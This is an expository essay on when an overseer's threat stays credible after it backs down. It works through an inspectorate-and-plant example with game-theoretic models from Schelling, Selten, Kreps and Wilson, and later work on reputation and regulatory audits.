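# Whether an overseer's threat to intervene is still believed after it has backed down

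## Threats, warnings and retreats: what each side faces

In the study of conflict and regulation, a threat is a declared commitment to harm another party if it crosses a line. Regulators threaten to close firms, and guarantor states threaten war against anyone who attacks the countries they protect. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it too, so the other side has reason to doubt it. Credibility is how likely the threatened party thinks it is that the threat will be carried out. Much of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American strategists had to persuade the Soviet Union that the United States would fight a ruinous war over Western Europe. Lawyers have since applied it to regulatory agencies.

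A problem arises when the threatened party crosses the line and the overseer does nothing. The overseer has to live with the violation, and sooner or later it will probably want to threaten again, in front of people who saw it back down. What they learned depends on what each side stood to gain and lose at the time.

Suppose an inspectorate supervises a chemical plant that discharges more solvent into a river than its permit allows. The inspectorate writes to the manager that it will close the plant if the discharge still exceeds the limit on 1 March. Closure would ruin the plant's results for the year, but it would also bring the inspectorate a lawsuit and anger the town's residents, many of whom work at the plant. On 1 March the discharge has not changed, and the inspectorate does not close the plant.

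The inspectorate is the overseer, the party that watches another's conduct and can intervene at a cost to both, and the plant is the watched party. Resolve is the overseer's willingness to bear the cost of intervening rather than accept the violation. An overseer retreats, or backs down, when it has threatened to intervene but does not do so after the watched party crosses the line.

### Threats and warnings

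Most later work starts from a distinction that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A threat, he wrote, asserts that one will do what one "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. He suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to act anyway, as when a landowner tells a trespasser that he will call the police. A warning adds no commitment. It passes on true information about what the speaker would want to do, and both sides gain if it prevents a clash that neither wants. Listeners may still disbelieve it, since the speaker may have trouble proving what he would want. But he needs to prove only that, whereas a landowner who threatens to shoot has to show that something would make him shoot against his own wishes.

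The manager cannot tell from the inspectorate's letter whether its officials would rather shut the plant than let the solvent flow. If they would, a plain warning would have been enough, without a declared commitment. If they would rather let it flow, nothing backs the commitment except the letter itself.

An inspector might send a letter threatening to intervene without meaning it, because a threat that works requires almost nothing more of the inspector. In his lecture notes on commitment in *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) writes that a threat is a burden to its maker only when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden when it succeeds. He is writing about superpowers, but the point holds for inspectors. The manager can work this out too. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, called the result a "built-in implausibility":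 the threatener would give something up to avoid the act that the victim is supposed to fear.

Schelling rejected the common view, roughly shared by the game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in the 1950s, that a threat is believable when it would hurt the target more than the threatener. Suppose a man at breakfast threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. He would suffer more than you, but whether you hand over the toast depends only on whether you think he has arranged things so that he must go through with it. Likewise, the manager gains little by weighing the plant's losses against the inspectorate's, and needs instead to judge which of its two options on 1 March the inspectorate would find less painful.

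### Deterring an act and compelling one

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop a party from starting something, from what he named "compellence", which aims to make it act. To deter, an overseer sets a limit, arranges the consequences of crossing it, and then waits, indefinitely if the threat works. Compellence needs a deadline, because without one the other side can put off complying indefinitely without ever defying the demand. The deadline is hard to choose, since the other side cannot comply in time if it is too early and has no need to comply if it is too late.

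Schelling pointed out that stopping conduct already under way looks like deterrence but has some of the character of compellence. The plant is discharging now, so the inspectorate must ask for a change and set a deadline. The deadline also fixes the day on which a retreat becomes visible, which is unwelcome for an overseer that doubts its own resolve.

Compellence also depends more on assurances than deterrence does. "One more step and I shoot" will not stop someone who expects to be shot for standing still. The manager has to believe that the plant will stay open if it meets the limit, and that the inspectorate will not come back in April with a lower one. People facing a deterrent threat can trust the assurance a little more each day that they behave and nothing happens, while those facing a compellent threat mostly have to rely on the overseer's past record.

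Compellent threats can work, even very large ones. Brigham Daniels, a law professor, uses the term "regulatory nukes" for sanctions so destructive that an agency can use them only in extreme cases. His *When Agencies Go Nuclear* (2012) opens with an ultimatum from the US Department of Defense to Yale Law School. The school had to admit military recruiters on the same terms as other employers, or the whole university would lose its federal funding, then about $300 million a year. The school fought in court, lost, and admitted the recruiters in 2007.

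### Four kinds of backing down

People say that an overseer "backed down" in at least four situations, and a watched party that treats them alike will misjudge its overseer.

In an exposed bluff, the inspectorate never meant to close the plant, and what happens on 1 March reveals this. In a similar case, the inspectorate means its threat but loses its nerve. Schelling noted that nations have bluffed, and have also meant their threats and changed their minds "when the chips were down". The manager can't tell the two cases apart, and for most purposes they are the same, because in both the overseer chose to tolerate the violation rather than fight over it. Daniels gives the example of the US Federal Communications Commission, which had repeatedly threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences for indecency but had never done so when he wrote. He adds that the agency had become a punchline, citing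 a *South Park* episode that used one swear word 162 times. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the show ran on cable, where the commission's decency rules didn't apply.

A retreat reveals less about an overseer's resolve when the overseer gives a good reason for it. Suppose the inspectorate announces that the plant's new treatment unit is stuck in a port, and moves the deadline to June. If the manager can see that this is true, he learns little about whether the inspectorate would close the plant. But an overseer that is unwilling to order a closure will look for reasons to delay. By the time Daniels wrote, Congress and the executive branch had three times extended the deadline of the REAL ID Act, which set federal standards for state driving licences. A state government watching the third extension had to judge how much of it was due to practical difficulty and how much to reluctance.

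An overseer may also settle after partial compliance. The plant cuts its excess discharge by half and signs a schedule for the rest, and the inspectorate shelves the closure. The threat still produced a concession. Early in his legal practice, Daniels worked on a case in which the Environmental Protection Agency threatened to veto a permit to dredge and fill a wetland, and the two sides negotiated a deal. As a student he had dismissed the veto as a curiosity. The agency had used it only thirteen times between 1972 and 2010, while the Army Corps of Engineers processed more than 1.3 million applications between 1988 and 2010 alone. Anyone who judged the threat by the number of vetoes would have missed its effect on that negotiation and counted the deal as a retreat.

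Silent non-enforcement is the hardest to interpret. When the date passes and nobody writes, the manager cannot tell whether the inspectorate missed the violation, is preparing its case, or has given up. American law forbids tax-exempt charities to endorse political candidates, and some churches tested the rule by endorsing candidates from the pulpit and mailing the sermons to the Internal Revenue Service. The agency had not responded when Daniels published. Because the churches had reported themselves, they had ruled out the most innocent explanation for the silence, that the agency did not know.

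### The game tree and its payoffs

The inspectorate moves first and either threatens or says nothing. The plant sees this and either complies or violates. If it complies, the matter ends. If it violates, the inspectorate either intervenes or lets the violation pass. Letting it pass is a retreat if the inspectorate had threatened, and inaction otherwise. Daniels draws almost the same decision tree for regulatory agencies but adds a final move in which the target may retaliate. Here, the inspectorate's cost of intervening includes the cost of any retaliation. The tree covers only full violations and full retreats, so it leaves out settlements and extensions.

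The overseer is one of two types. A resolute overseer prefers intervening to tolerating a violation, and a reluctant one does not. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units, and each includes everything the party cares about in that outcome.

| Outcome | Plant | Reluctant overseer | Resolute overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant violates, overseer tolerates it | +2 | −4 | −4 |
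| Plant violates, overseer intervenes | −6 | −6 | −3 |

Both types of overseer dislike the violation equally, but they differ in how much closure would hurt them, which may depend on the size of the legal budget or how close an election is. An overseer can also change type. In 1987 the body that governs American college sport cancelled a season of football at Southern Methodist University, whose programme was still suffering fifteen years later. Daniels reports that twenty other college programmes qualified for the same penalty over a fifteen-year period, and that the body spared every one. *Sports Illustrated* attributed this to the damage at Southern Methodist. If so, the overseer had learned the consequences of intervening and was no longer willing to accept them.

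Now the manager's decision. Let q be the probability he gives to closure if the plant violates. Compliance is worth 0. Violation is worth +2 if the inspectorate lets it pass and −6 if it does not, so on average it is worth

2(1 − q) − 6q = 2 − 8q.

This equals 0 when q is 0.25. The plant complies if the manager puts the chance of intervention above 25%, and violates if he puts it below. At 20% a violation is worth +0.4 to him, and at 30% it is worth −0.4. The threat can therefore work even if the manager thinks the overseer probably won't intervene, as long as he puts the chance of that below 75%.

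In general, the threshold equals the gain from an unpunished violation divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from closure, here 2/(2 + 6). If the plant's loss from closure were 18 instead of 6, a 10% chance of closure would be enough. But a larger threat may not deter better, because a harsher sanction usually hurts the overseer more as well, and q may fall faster than the threshold does. Daniels makes this point about agencies whose largest threats are the least believable.

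The 25% threshold also depends on the manager trusting the assurance. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the inspectorate will close the plant even after it complies, compliance is worth −0.6 rather than 0, and the threshold rises to 32.5%. An overseer that seems vindictive or erratic therefore needs a more credible threat to get the same obedience.

### Why the reluctant overseer's threat fails

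Suppose first that the manager knows which type he faces. We can then solve the game by working back from the last move. On 1 March, with the violation in front of it, a reluctant inspectorate chooses between −6 for closing the plant and −4 for doing nothing, so it does nothing. The manager foresees this and violates, because violating gives him +2 and complying gives him 0. The inspectorate can therefore see that its letter will make no difference, since it ends up with −4 whether it threatens or not. A resolute inspectorate would close the plant, because closing gives it −3 and doing nothing gives it −4. The manager foresees this and complies, so the inspectorate never has to close the plant.

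This reasoning applies subgame perfection, the requirement that every planned action, including a threat, be worth carrying out when its moment comes. It is stricter than the older idea of a Nash equilibrium, which a background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics defines as a combination of strategies, one per player, each of them optimal against the others. The reluctant inspectorate shows why the older test is too weak. Suppose it plans to close the plant if the plant violates, and the plant plans to comply. Neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. The plant would get −6 instead of 0 by violating, and the inspectorate already gets 0, its best possible result. Because the plant complies, the threat is never tested, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium even though they rely on a closure that the inspectorate would never order.

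In his notes, Slantchev finds the same flaw in a game between a defender and a challenger who can escalate a crisis. The pure-strategy Nash equilibria are identical whether the challenger is weak and would give way if resisted, or tough and would attack, so they are little help to a defender deciding whether to resist. Working back from the last move does distinguish the two types of challenger.

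The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the refinement. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling's questions about commitment helped lead Selten to it. Selten first called such equilibria "perfect". He renamed them "subgame perfect" in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he reserved "perfect" for equilibria that pass a stricter test.

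Real managers seldom know whether their inspectorate is resolute or reluctant. In a single encounter, a resolute overseer always intervenes and a reluctant one never does, so q is the chance that this overseer is resolute. If the manager puts that chance above 25%, he complies, even when the inspectorate is reluctant, because he cannot tell it from a resolute one. Its letter does not change his estimate, since both types would send the same letter and lose nothing by doing so.

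If the manager defies the threat, retreat is the sensible choice for a reluctant overseer, because −4 is better than −6. Retreating is also no worse than never having threatened, which also ends in −4. Daniels is certain that an agency that threatens and then does nothing would have done better never to threaten. He is wrong about the payoffs of a single encounter, and can be right only if there is another encounter with a manager who remembers that the gates stayed open on 1 March.

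## Testing whether a threat could be believed in the first place

An overseer can lose credibility by backing down only if it had some to begin with. In a single encounter, a reluctant inspectorate has some only because the manager might mistake it for a resolute one. But an inspectorate usually supervises more than one plant. If closing the first plant would frighten the managers of the others, even a reluctant inspectorate might find the closure worthwhile, and the first manager would then have reason to believe its threat. Selten examined this idea in 1978 with a story about a chain store, and found that the idea fails completely under the usual assumptions.

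### Twenty plants in a row

The chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town, one local competitor decides in turn whether to open a rival shop, and all the others learn what happened. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) restates the payoffs. If a competitor stays out, he earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If he enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. The chain is the overseer, the competitors are the watched parties, entering is the violation and a price war is the intervention. In the inspectorate's version, 20 plants have deadlines that fall one after another, and every manager sees what happened to the plants before his.

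Fighting early looks sensible. Trockel calculates that if a chain fights the first seven competitors and this deters the next nine, it earns 45 from those nine markets alone, compared with 40 from sharing all 20.

The reasoning can also start from the last plant. When its deadline passes, no later managers are left to deter, so a reluctant inspectorate tolerates the violation, whatever it did to the other 19. Manager 20 can see this and violates. Manager 19 then works out that the inspectorate would gain nothing by closing his plant, because doing so could not change what manager 20 will do, so he violates too. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, repeats this reasoning market by market, back to the first. All 20 managers violate, and the inspectorate never closes anything. Selten called this a paradox because deterrence still seemed plausible to him after he had proved that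 it could not work.

### A small chance that the overseer is resolute

Manager 20 reasons from certainty. As Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, observe, a watched party in his position would stay certain even after seeing an intervention against every one of his predecessors. Hardly anyone is that sure of another's motives. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, therefore let the watched parties begin with a small suspicion that the overseer is resolute. These are the payoffs from each encounter:

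| Outcome | Watched party | Reluctant overseer | Resolute overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| Violates, overseer tolerates it | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| Violates, overseer intervenes | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here *a* is greater than 1, and *b* lies between 0 and 1. A violation is worth *b* minus the chance of intervention, so *b* is the credibility at which a watched party is indifferent between violating and complying. For the plant, dividing the manager's +2 and −6 by 8 gives *b* = 0.25, the 25% threshold found earlier. Compared with toleration, closure leaves the reluctant inspectorate 2 points worse off and compliance leaves it 4 points better off, so *a* = 4/2 = 2.

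Let *n* be the number of encounters left, including the present one, and let *p* be the probability that the watched parties currently assign to the overseer being resolute. If a watched party complies, *p* doesn't change, because neither type of overseer had to act. If the overseer backs down, *p* falls to zero and stays there. If it intervenes, *p* rises to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, or doesn't change if it was already at least that high.

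A resolute overseer always intervenes. A reluctant one also intervenes for certain while *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹. Below that level it has to randomise, because neither simple policy would hold up. If it always intervened, an intervention would teach the next watched party nothing, *p* would remain too low to deter, and the overseer would have paid for nothing. If it never intervened, a single intervention would prove an overseer resolute, and a reluctant one would usually be glad to buy that proof. So it intervenes with probability

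(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹].

At this rate, an intervention raises *p*, by Bayes' rule, to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, the value at which the next watched party is indifferent. The present watched party's overall chance of facing intervention, including the chance that the overseer is resolute, is *p*/*b*ⁿ⁻¹. It complies if this is more than *b*, or equivalently if *p* is more than *b*ⁿ. Since *b* is less than 1, that threshold shrinks quickly as *n* grows.

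Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which *p* starts at 1/10 and *b* is 1/2:

| Encounters left | *p* needed for compliance | Chance that a reluctant overseer would intervene | Overall chance of intervention | Watched party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 3.1% or less | 100% | 100% | Complies |
| 4 | 6.25% | 78% | 80% | Complies |
| 3 | 12.5% | 33% | 40% | Violates |

With four encounters left, a reluctant overseer might back down, but the chance of intervention is 80%, far above the 50% that a watched party would risk, so the watched party complies. With three left, the chance drops to 40%, so the first violation occurs. If the overseer tolerates it, the last two watched parties also violate. If the overseer intervenes, *p* rises from 10% to 25%, which is the threshold with two left, and the next watched party complies with probability 1/*a*. This makes a reluctant overseer indifferent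 between intervening and backing down, because by intervening it loses 1 but has a 1/*a* chance of gaining *a*.

Over 20 encounters, a reluctant overseer gets the first 17 watched parties to comply, while Selten's overseer gets no compliance at all. A suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to deter while more than ten encounters remain.

For the plants, where *b* is 0.25, a 10% suspicion that the inspectorate is willing to close plants is enough to make every manager but the last comply. If the first manager violates anyway, the inspectorate loses 2 points by closing his plant but preserves the compliance of 18 others, worth 4 points each, or 72 in all. A reluctant inspectorate that understood this would close the plant. The manager should therefore believe the letter even if he is fairly sure that nobody at the inspectorate wants to close anything. Laboratory experiments have since tested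 whether people reason this way.

However, years without a violation are poor evidence of an overseer's resolve, because a reluctant overseer would have had the same record. In this model, after 19 deadlines have been met, manager 20 still puts *p* at 10%, as the first manager did, and he violates.

### Why one retreat ends it

In Kreps and Wilson's model, once the overseer tolerates one violation, every later watched party commits one too, and the overseer tolerates them all. This result follows partly from Bayes' rule and partly from an assumption.

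An observer can use Bayes' rule to revise a probability only after an event that had some chance of happening. In the worked example, a reluctant overseer has some chance of backing down only in the last four encounters. A resolute one never backs down, so a retreat at that stage proves the overseer reluctant, and *p* must fall to zero. With five or more encounters left, both types are certain to intervene. A retreat then has a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule cannot determine the new value of *p*. Kreps and Wilson stipulate that *p* falls to zero here too, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. An overseer has the most to lose early in a long series, and the fall in *p* after a retreat at that stage depends entirely on this assumption.

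Kreps and Wilson note that deterrence in their example also holds under a milder assumption, that an early retreat pushes *p* below 1/16, or about 6%. Suppose it pushes *p* to 5%. Watched parties would then keep complying until four encounters remained, instead of three. The overseer would lose one compliance, worth *a*, which is more than the loss of 1 it avoided by backing down, so a reluctant overseer would still prefer to intervene. But an overseer that backed down by mistake would keep nearly all its power to deter. An early retreat could therefore lose the overseer one compliance or all of them, depending on what watched parties believe afterward, which the mathematics leaves open.

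Choosing zero is still reasonable, because backing down hurts a resolute overseer at once and invites more violations later, whereas a reluctant one at least avoids the immediate loss from intervening. An observer who sees a retreat therefore has reason to suspect that the overseer is reluctant. Kreps and Wilson impose a weaker form of this idea, which they call plausibility, requiring that an extra intervention in an overseer's record never lower *p*. Without that condition, odd equilibria survive. In one, with two encounters left and a two-thirds probability that the overseer is resolute, both types back down at the first violation because the next watched party would take an intervention as a sign of weakness. With the condition, and leaving aside exact ties, the pattern in the worked example is the only pattern of play possible in equilibrium.

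The assumption that a retreat has no innocent causes is harder to defend. The model's overseer has two types and two possible actions, and everyone sees which action it took. Nothing outside its control, such as a treatment unit stuck in a port, ever keeps it from intervening. If resolute overseers sometimes hold back for good reasons, a retreat always has some chance of happening, so Bayes' rule applies throughout and *p* falls without reaching zero. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that reputation in their model is fragile. They add that its power seems to come from this fragility, which makes sense because a reluctant overseer will try hardest to avoid a retreat when retreating would be ruinous.

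A later intervention can't repair the damage. If one closure could restore the managers' fear, even a reluctant inspectorate would order one. The managers would foresee this, so they would learn nothing about the inspectorate's resolve from the closure. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) proves, by working back from the last encounter, that *p* stays at zero, although later models let a lost reputation recover by allowing the overseer's type to change.

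### Other doubts that can deter

Milgrom and Roberts published their model in the same journal issue as Kreps and Wilson, and reached the same result by assuming a different kind of uncertainty. In their model, the typical overseer always loses by intervening. The watched parties know this, but they can't be sure the overseer is making choices at all, because there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always intervening and another small chance that it follows a fixed rule of never intervening. An overseer bound by the first rule cannot back down, so after a single retreat, however early, the watched parties can rule out that kind of overseer. This makes it easier to justify their belief in a resolute overseer falling to zero than in Kreps and Wilson's version, but it requires the resolute overseer to follow its rule without thinking.

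Milgrom and Roberts also let the cost of intervening vary from one overseer to another, and let some watched parties gain so much from violating that they would do it even if intervention were certain. Any overseer that would intervene with few encounters left would also intervene with more left. Deterrence survives even as the doubts shrink towards zero. They mention a possible real case, the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States against Maxwell House. Those wars may have persuaded Procter & Gamble to stay out of New York City, though the two economists do not try to prove it.

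Deterrence can survive even when every watched party knows that the overseer is reluctant, a point Kreps and Wilson credit to Milgrom. If each watched party is unsure whether the others know, each expects the overseer to intervene to deter those who might not. Selten's result returns only if the overseer's reluctance is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

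Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could derive almost any behaviour by choosing the right small uncertainty, and they saw nothing in game theory that would determine which one to choose. The 10% in their example has to be based on something else, such as what the managers know about this inspectorate's staff, budget and politics.

The overseer may also be unsure whether intervention hurts the watched party enough to stop it. If the overseer faces the same party every time, both sides then have a reputation to protect, and each keeps going in the hope that the other will give in first. Kreps and Wilson solve a continuous-time version of this contest. With *b* = 1/2, *a* = 2 and a 10% chance that the overseer is resolute, their formula implies that the contest is even when there is a 32% chance that the watched party would violate regardless of intervention. If that chance is only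 10%, a reluctant overseer can expect about two-thirds of what full compliance would bring, but above 32% it can expect nothing.

### News about the overseer

Watched parties also learn about an overseer from sources other than its interventions, such as an inspectorate's published budget, an interview with a former director, or a judge's decision to throw out a similar closure. Dilmé and Kolb add such news to the chain-store game. After every encounter, everyone sees a signal, which the overseer cannot control, about the overseer's type. Resolute and reluctant overseers tend to produce different signals, but the signals overlap enough that no single one reveals which type the overseer is.

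More encounters ahead make a reputation more valuable, but they also bring more news, which makes the reputation harder to keep. In the long run, the news about a reluctant overseer lowers *p* towards zero even if the overseer never backs down. Dilmé and Kolb prove that a long enough series of encounters will still deter early violations, however small *p* is at the start, if and only if the overseer loses no more than a certain amount by intervening once.

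After a reluctant overseer intervenes and raises *p*, watched parties comply until news lowers *p* to the level at which they violate. The threshold is the expected value of that compliance to the overseer, with later encounters discounted. It is higher when the overseer is more patient or values compliance more, and when intervention hurts the watched party more. It is lower when the watched party gains more from violating. The revised version, *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026), relates the waiting time to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two possibilities can be distinguished from signals.

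The result matters most for overseers that lose a great deal by intervening. Without news, a patient enough overseer with a long enough future would accept almost any loss to keep its reputation. News puts a limit on the loss it would accept, however patient it is. Suppose that after each war it fights, a reluctant guarantor state can expect eight more peaceful years before news reveals its reluctance. If a war harms it more than eight peaceful years benefit it, full deterrence fails. A challenger who thinks the guarantor sufficiently unlikely to be resolute will attack, even if a thousand years lie ahead.

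Kreps and Wilson's result holds when the signals are very vague. When the signals are very clear, the watched parties behave as they would in a single encounter. Between these extremes, vaguer signals do not always help the overseer. If the overseer is impatient, they can weaken deterrence by making an early collapse of *p* more likely.

Once an overseer's *p* has fallen to zero, favorable evidence cannot raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the observer's prior odds, and any multiple of zero is zero.

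### Watched parties who keep testing

So far the overseer has acted only after a violation that everyone could see. Many regulators must decide whether to investigate before they know if there is a violation. Özdoğan and Barlo (2021), in *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation*, study a regulator that audits either diligently or lazily, and agents who report either truthfully or untruthfully. A diligent audit takes more work and catches an untruthful report with some fixed probability, while a lazy one never catches any. The public sees only the detections. One type of regulator is always diligent, and the other prefers to audit lazily when the agent is truthful.

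If each agent reports only once and can see the record of detections, a patient regulator can secure truthful reporting permanently. In one of the paper's numerical examples, agents start with a 50% belief that the regulator is the diligent type, and report truthfully once that belief reaches 89%. Each detection multiplies the belief by 9/8 and each undetected untruthful report multiplies it by 3/4, so five detections in a row are enough. After that, the agents report truthfully, so there is nothing to detect and the regulator can stop auditing without anyone finding out. A missed violation does limited damage to the belief because even a diligent regulator misses some, whereas a tough overseer in Kreps and Wilson's model always intervenes.

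The outcome changes when one patient agent returns every time and occasionally misreports as a test. Unlike the regulator, she knows when she lied and whether anything happened. Once the regulator trusts her to be honest, it stops auditing, and she eventually discovers this through her tests. Özdoğan and Barlo prove that if both sides are patient enough, she can't settle permanently into honesty broken only by rare tests. Their proof assumes that she misreports with at least a small probability in every period, and they leave open whether permanent good behaviour is possible without that assumption. The assumption is plausible because a patient agent can use what she learns for years, whereas an agent who reports only once would be taking the risk for her successors' benefit.

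Kreps and Wilson found that when only the overseer's type is in doubt, it makes no difference whether the overseer meets 20 watched parties once each or one of them 20 times. The two results are compatible because Kreps and Wilson's overseer has nothing to do until someone violates, and then everyone sees what it does, so it cannot slacken in secret. The inspectorate's letter with its 1 March deadline is a visible threat of this kind. The inspectorate's routine sampling of the river is closer to Özdoğan and Barlo's audits, and a manager who expects to run the plant for 20 years has good reason to test it.

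### Before sending the letter

An overseer can use these models before it makes a threat, and an outsider can use them after the overseer backs down to judge how much credibility it had to lose.

The first thing to check is how many encounters remain. In Kreps and Wilson's model the violations come at the end, and their number depends on how tempting a violation is. With *b* at 0.25 and *p* at 10%, an inspectorate loses only the last plant. If violations are so lucrative, or closures so mild, that *b* is 0.8, it loses the last ten of its 20. An unknown end date helps only in some cases. Rasmussen explains that an inspectorate that will lose its powers at some uncertain date before 2030 is in much the same position as one with a fixed end, because the time left can only shrink. If it instead faces the same chance of abolition every year, there is no last encounter from which to reason backwards,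 but so many patterns of behaviour are then consistent with the theory that it hardly predicts anything.

The overseer also needs managers to know and remember what it has done, since a closure deters only those who hear of it. In Özdoğan and Barlo's model, agents who see only the last few results may never see enough detections to be convinced, so a regulator facing such agents would want to publish its whole record. Replacing the regulator too often also weakens the threat, because no regulator stays long enough for a reputation to be worth building.

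Some watched parties may violate whatever the overseer does, which makes a reputation for intervening much less valuable. An overseer might, for example, value each encounter at 90% of the one before. By Milgrom and Roberts's formula, if certain intervention would deter everyone, this overseer would accept a loss of up to nine times the value of one compliance to establish that it always intervenes. If one watched party in ten would violate regardless, it would accept a loss of only about four times that value.

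An overseer needs only modest patience to maintain its reputation. With *a* = 2, as at the inspectorate, reputation collapses in Kreps and Wilson's model only if the overseer values the next encounter at less than a third of the present one, as an official who retires next month might well do. For a watched party, however, patience is a reason to probe, at least where the overseer can slacken without being noticed.

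Other information could still undermine the threat. The inspectorate loses only half as much from a closure as it gains from one plant's compliance, so in Dilmé and Kolb's model the threat would stop working only if news exposed the inspectorate almost at once. A leaked memo in which the director rules out closures would be news of that kind. If all 20 managers have read it, and each knows that the others have, Selten's argument applies in full, and the inspectorate already has no credibility when it backs down on 1 March.

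## Estimating how much credibility a retreat has cost

In Kreps and Wilson's model, an overseer loses all its credibility with a single retreat, but real overseers are less predictable. A resolute inspectorate may fail to close a plant because a judge blocks the order or its only lawyer on the case is ill. A reluctant one may close a plant after a newspaper prints a photograph of dead fish. A retreat is therefore evidence of reluctance but not proof, and a plant manager can use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should lower his estimate that the inspectorate is resolute.

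Suppose that a resolute inspectorate intervenes after 90% of violations and a reluctant one after 20%, and that the manager at first thinks the two types are equally likely. These numbers are invented, but the method would be the same with better ones.

### One retreat, then another

Before the first deadline, the manager puts the chance of closure at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. The plant's usual threshold is 25%, so he would normally comply. But this spring a rush order makes an unpunished violation worth 8 to him instead of 2. That raises the threshold to 8/(8 + 6), or 57%, so he violates, and the inspectorate does nothing.

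If 100 inspectorates, 50 of each type, all faced a violation, 5 of the resolute ones and 40 of the reluctant ones would back down. His inspectorate is one of these 45, so he should lower his estimate of the probability that it is resolute from 50% to 5/45, or 11%. The chance that it will intervene next time is 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.2, or 28%.

That is still above 25%, so the manager goes back to complying once the rush order is finished, and the inspectorate may conclude that its retreat did no harm. A smaller order then raises the gain from violating to 3. The threshold becomes 3/(3 + 6), or one third, so he violates again and the inspectorate backs down again. Of all inspectorates that would back down twice, only one in 65 is resolute. Credibility is now 21%, so the manager keeps violating even when the gain returns to 2 and the threshold to 25%.

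| Retreats so far | Probability that the inspectorate is resolute | Credibility | Gain above which the plant violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 11% | 28% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 21% | 1.6 |

The last column comes from solving the threshold formula for the gain, which gives 6*q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the credibility. The first retreat lowers credibility by 27 percentage points and the second by only 7, but the plant violates routinely only after the second. An inspectorate that judged its retreats by the number of violations that followed would wrongly conclude that the second did more damage to its credibility.

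Comparing how likely the inspectorate's record is under a reluctant overseer and under a resolute one avoids most of the arithmetic. If the manager starts from even odds, the threat deters this plant, at the usual gain, until the record is 13 times as likely under a reluctant overseer. One retreat is 8 times as likely and two are 64 times as likely, so he would start violating after the second. The starting belief matters less than one might expect. A manager who began 80% sure that the inspectorate was resolute would also start violating after two retreats, when the threat's credibility would be down to 24%. One who began only 20% sure would start after a single retreat.

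The second retreat counts in full only if it had a separate cause. If the same court order blocked both closures, the manager learns nothing new from the second. Credibility cannot fall below 20% here, however many times the inspectorate backs down, because even reluctant inspectorates sometimes act. A plant that would lose 10 from closure instead of 6 has a threshold of 17%, so the threat would still deter it after any number of retreats.

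### When the overseer has a reason

Now suppose that the inspectorate lets the first deadline pass because the plant's new treatment unit is stuck in a port. Say that 70% of resolute inspectorates would wait for the unit, as would 90% of reluctant ones. Of the 100 imagined inspectorates, 35 resolute and 45 reluctant ones now back down, so the probability that this one is resolute is 35/80, or 44%. Its credibility at the next deadline, assuming no shipping delay this time, is 51%. The retreat has lowered its credibility by only 4 points, compared with 27 if it had backed down without this reason.

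The late ship helps as a reason because it would have stopped a resolute overseer too. If the inspectorate truthfully explains that its director dislikes publicity, the manager should hardly change his estimate, because that reason mostly stops reluctant overseers. Credibility can also fall gradually even when there is a good reason for each retreat. Three retreats, each with an independent reason as good as the late ship, would leave it at 42%.

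The manager knows about the ship because he ordered the unit. Managers of other plants have only the inspectorate's announcement, and any inspectorate that backs down can make one. If both types always give some reason, these managers learn nothing from hearing a reason, and their estimate falls to 28%, as if the inspectorate had stayed silent.

One of them might call the shipping company and learn that the unit arrived in January. Suppose that real obstacles of this kind affect one deadline in ten. They then account for 7 of the 10 retreats that a resolute inspectorate makes per 100 deadlines. It backs down without an obstacle only about 3% of the time, whereas a reluctant one does so about 79% of the time. After a single such retreat, the manager's estimate falls to 23%, below his threshold. An overseer with a genuine reason therefore benefits from publishing the shipping documents. Failing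 to publish them when it easily could is itself a reason for suspicion.

### Resolve, honesty and judgement

A manager who catches the inspectorate in a false excuse learns about its honesty as well as its willingness to close plants. The political scientist Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states also have a reputation for honesty. In her theory, states quarrel repeatedly over issues whose importance to each side varies, and only the state itself knows how much it cares about the current one. A state could easily claim every time that it was ready to fight. But if others catch it bluffing, they stop believing what it says for a while, and it can't use diplomacy to get its way in a dispute that matters to it. States therefore have a reason to concede minor issues openly and save their threats for major ones.

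The difference affects what an overseer should do when it does not intend to act. An inspectorate that tolerates a violation shows weak resolve whether or not it first sent a letter threatening punishment, but it damages its reputation for honesty only if it sent one. Suppose managers expect closure after 20% of violations the inspectorate has said nothing about, and after 55% of those it has threatened to punish. Once they catch it bluffing, they ignore its letters and expect closure after 20% of violations in both cases. If it had kept quiet, a later threat would still have raised their expectation of closure by 35 percentage points.

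An assessor can tell which kind of credibility an inspectorate has lost by checking whether plants that received no threat letter also begin violating. If they do, the inspectorate has lost its reputation for resolve. If only the plants that received letters change their behavior, managers have stopped believing the letters.

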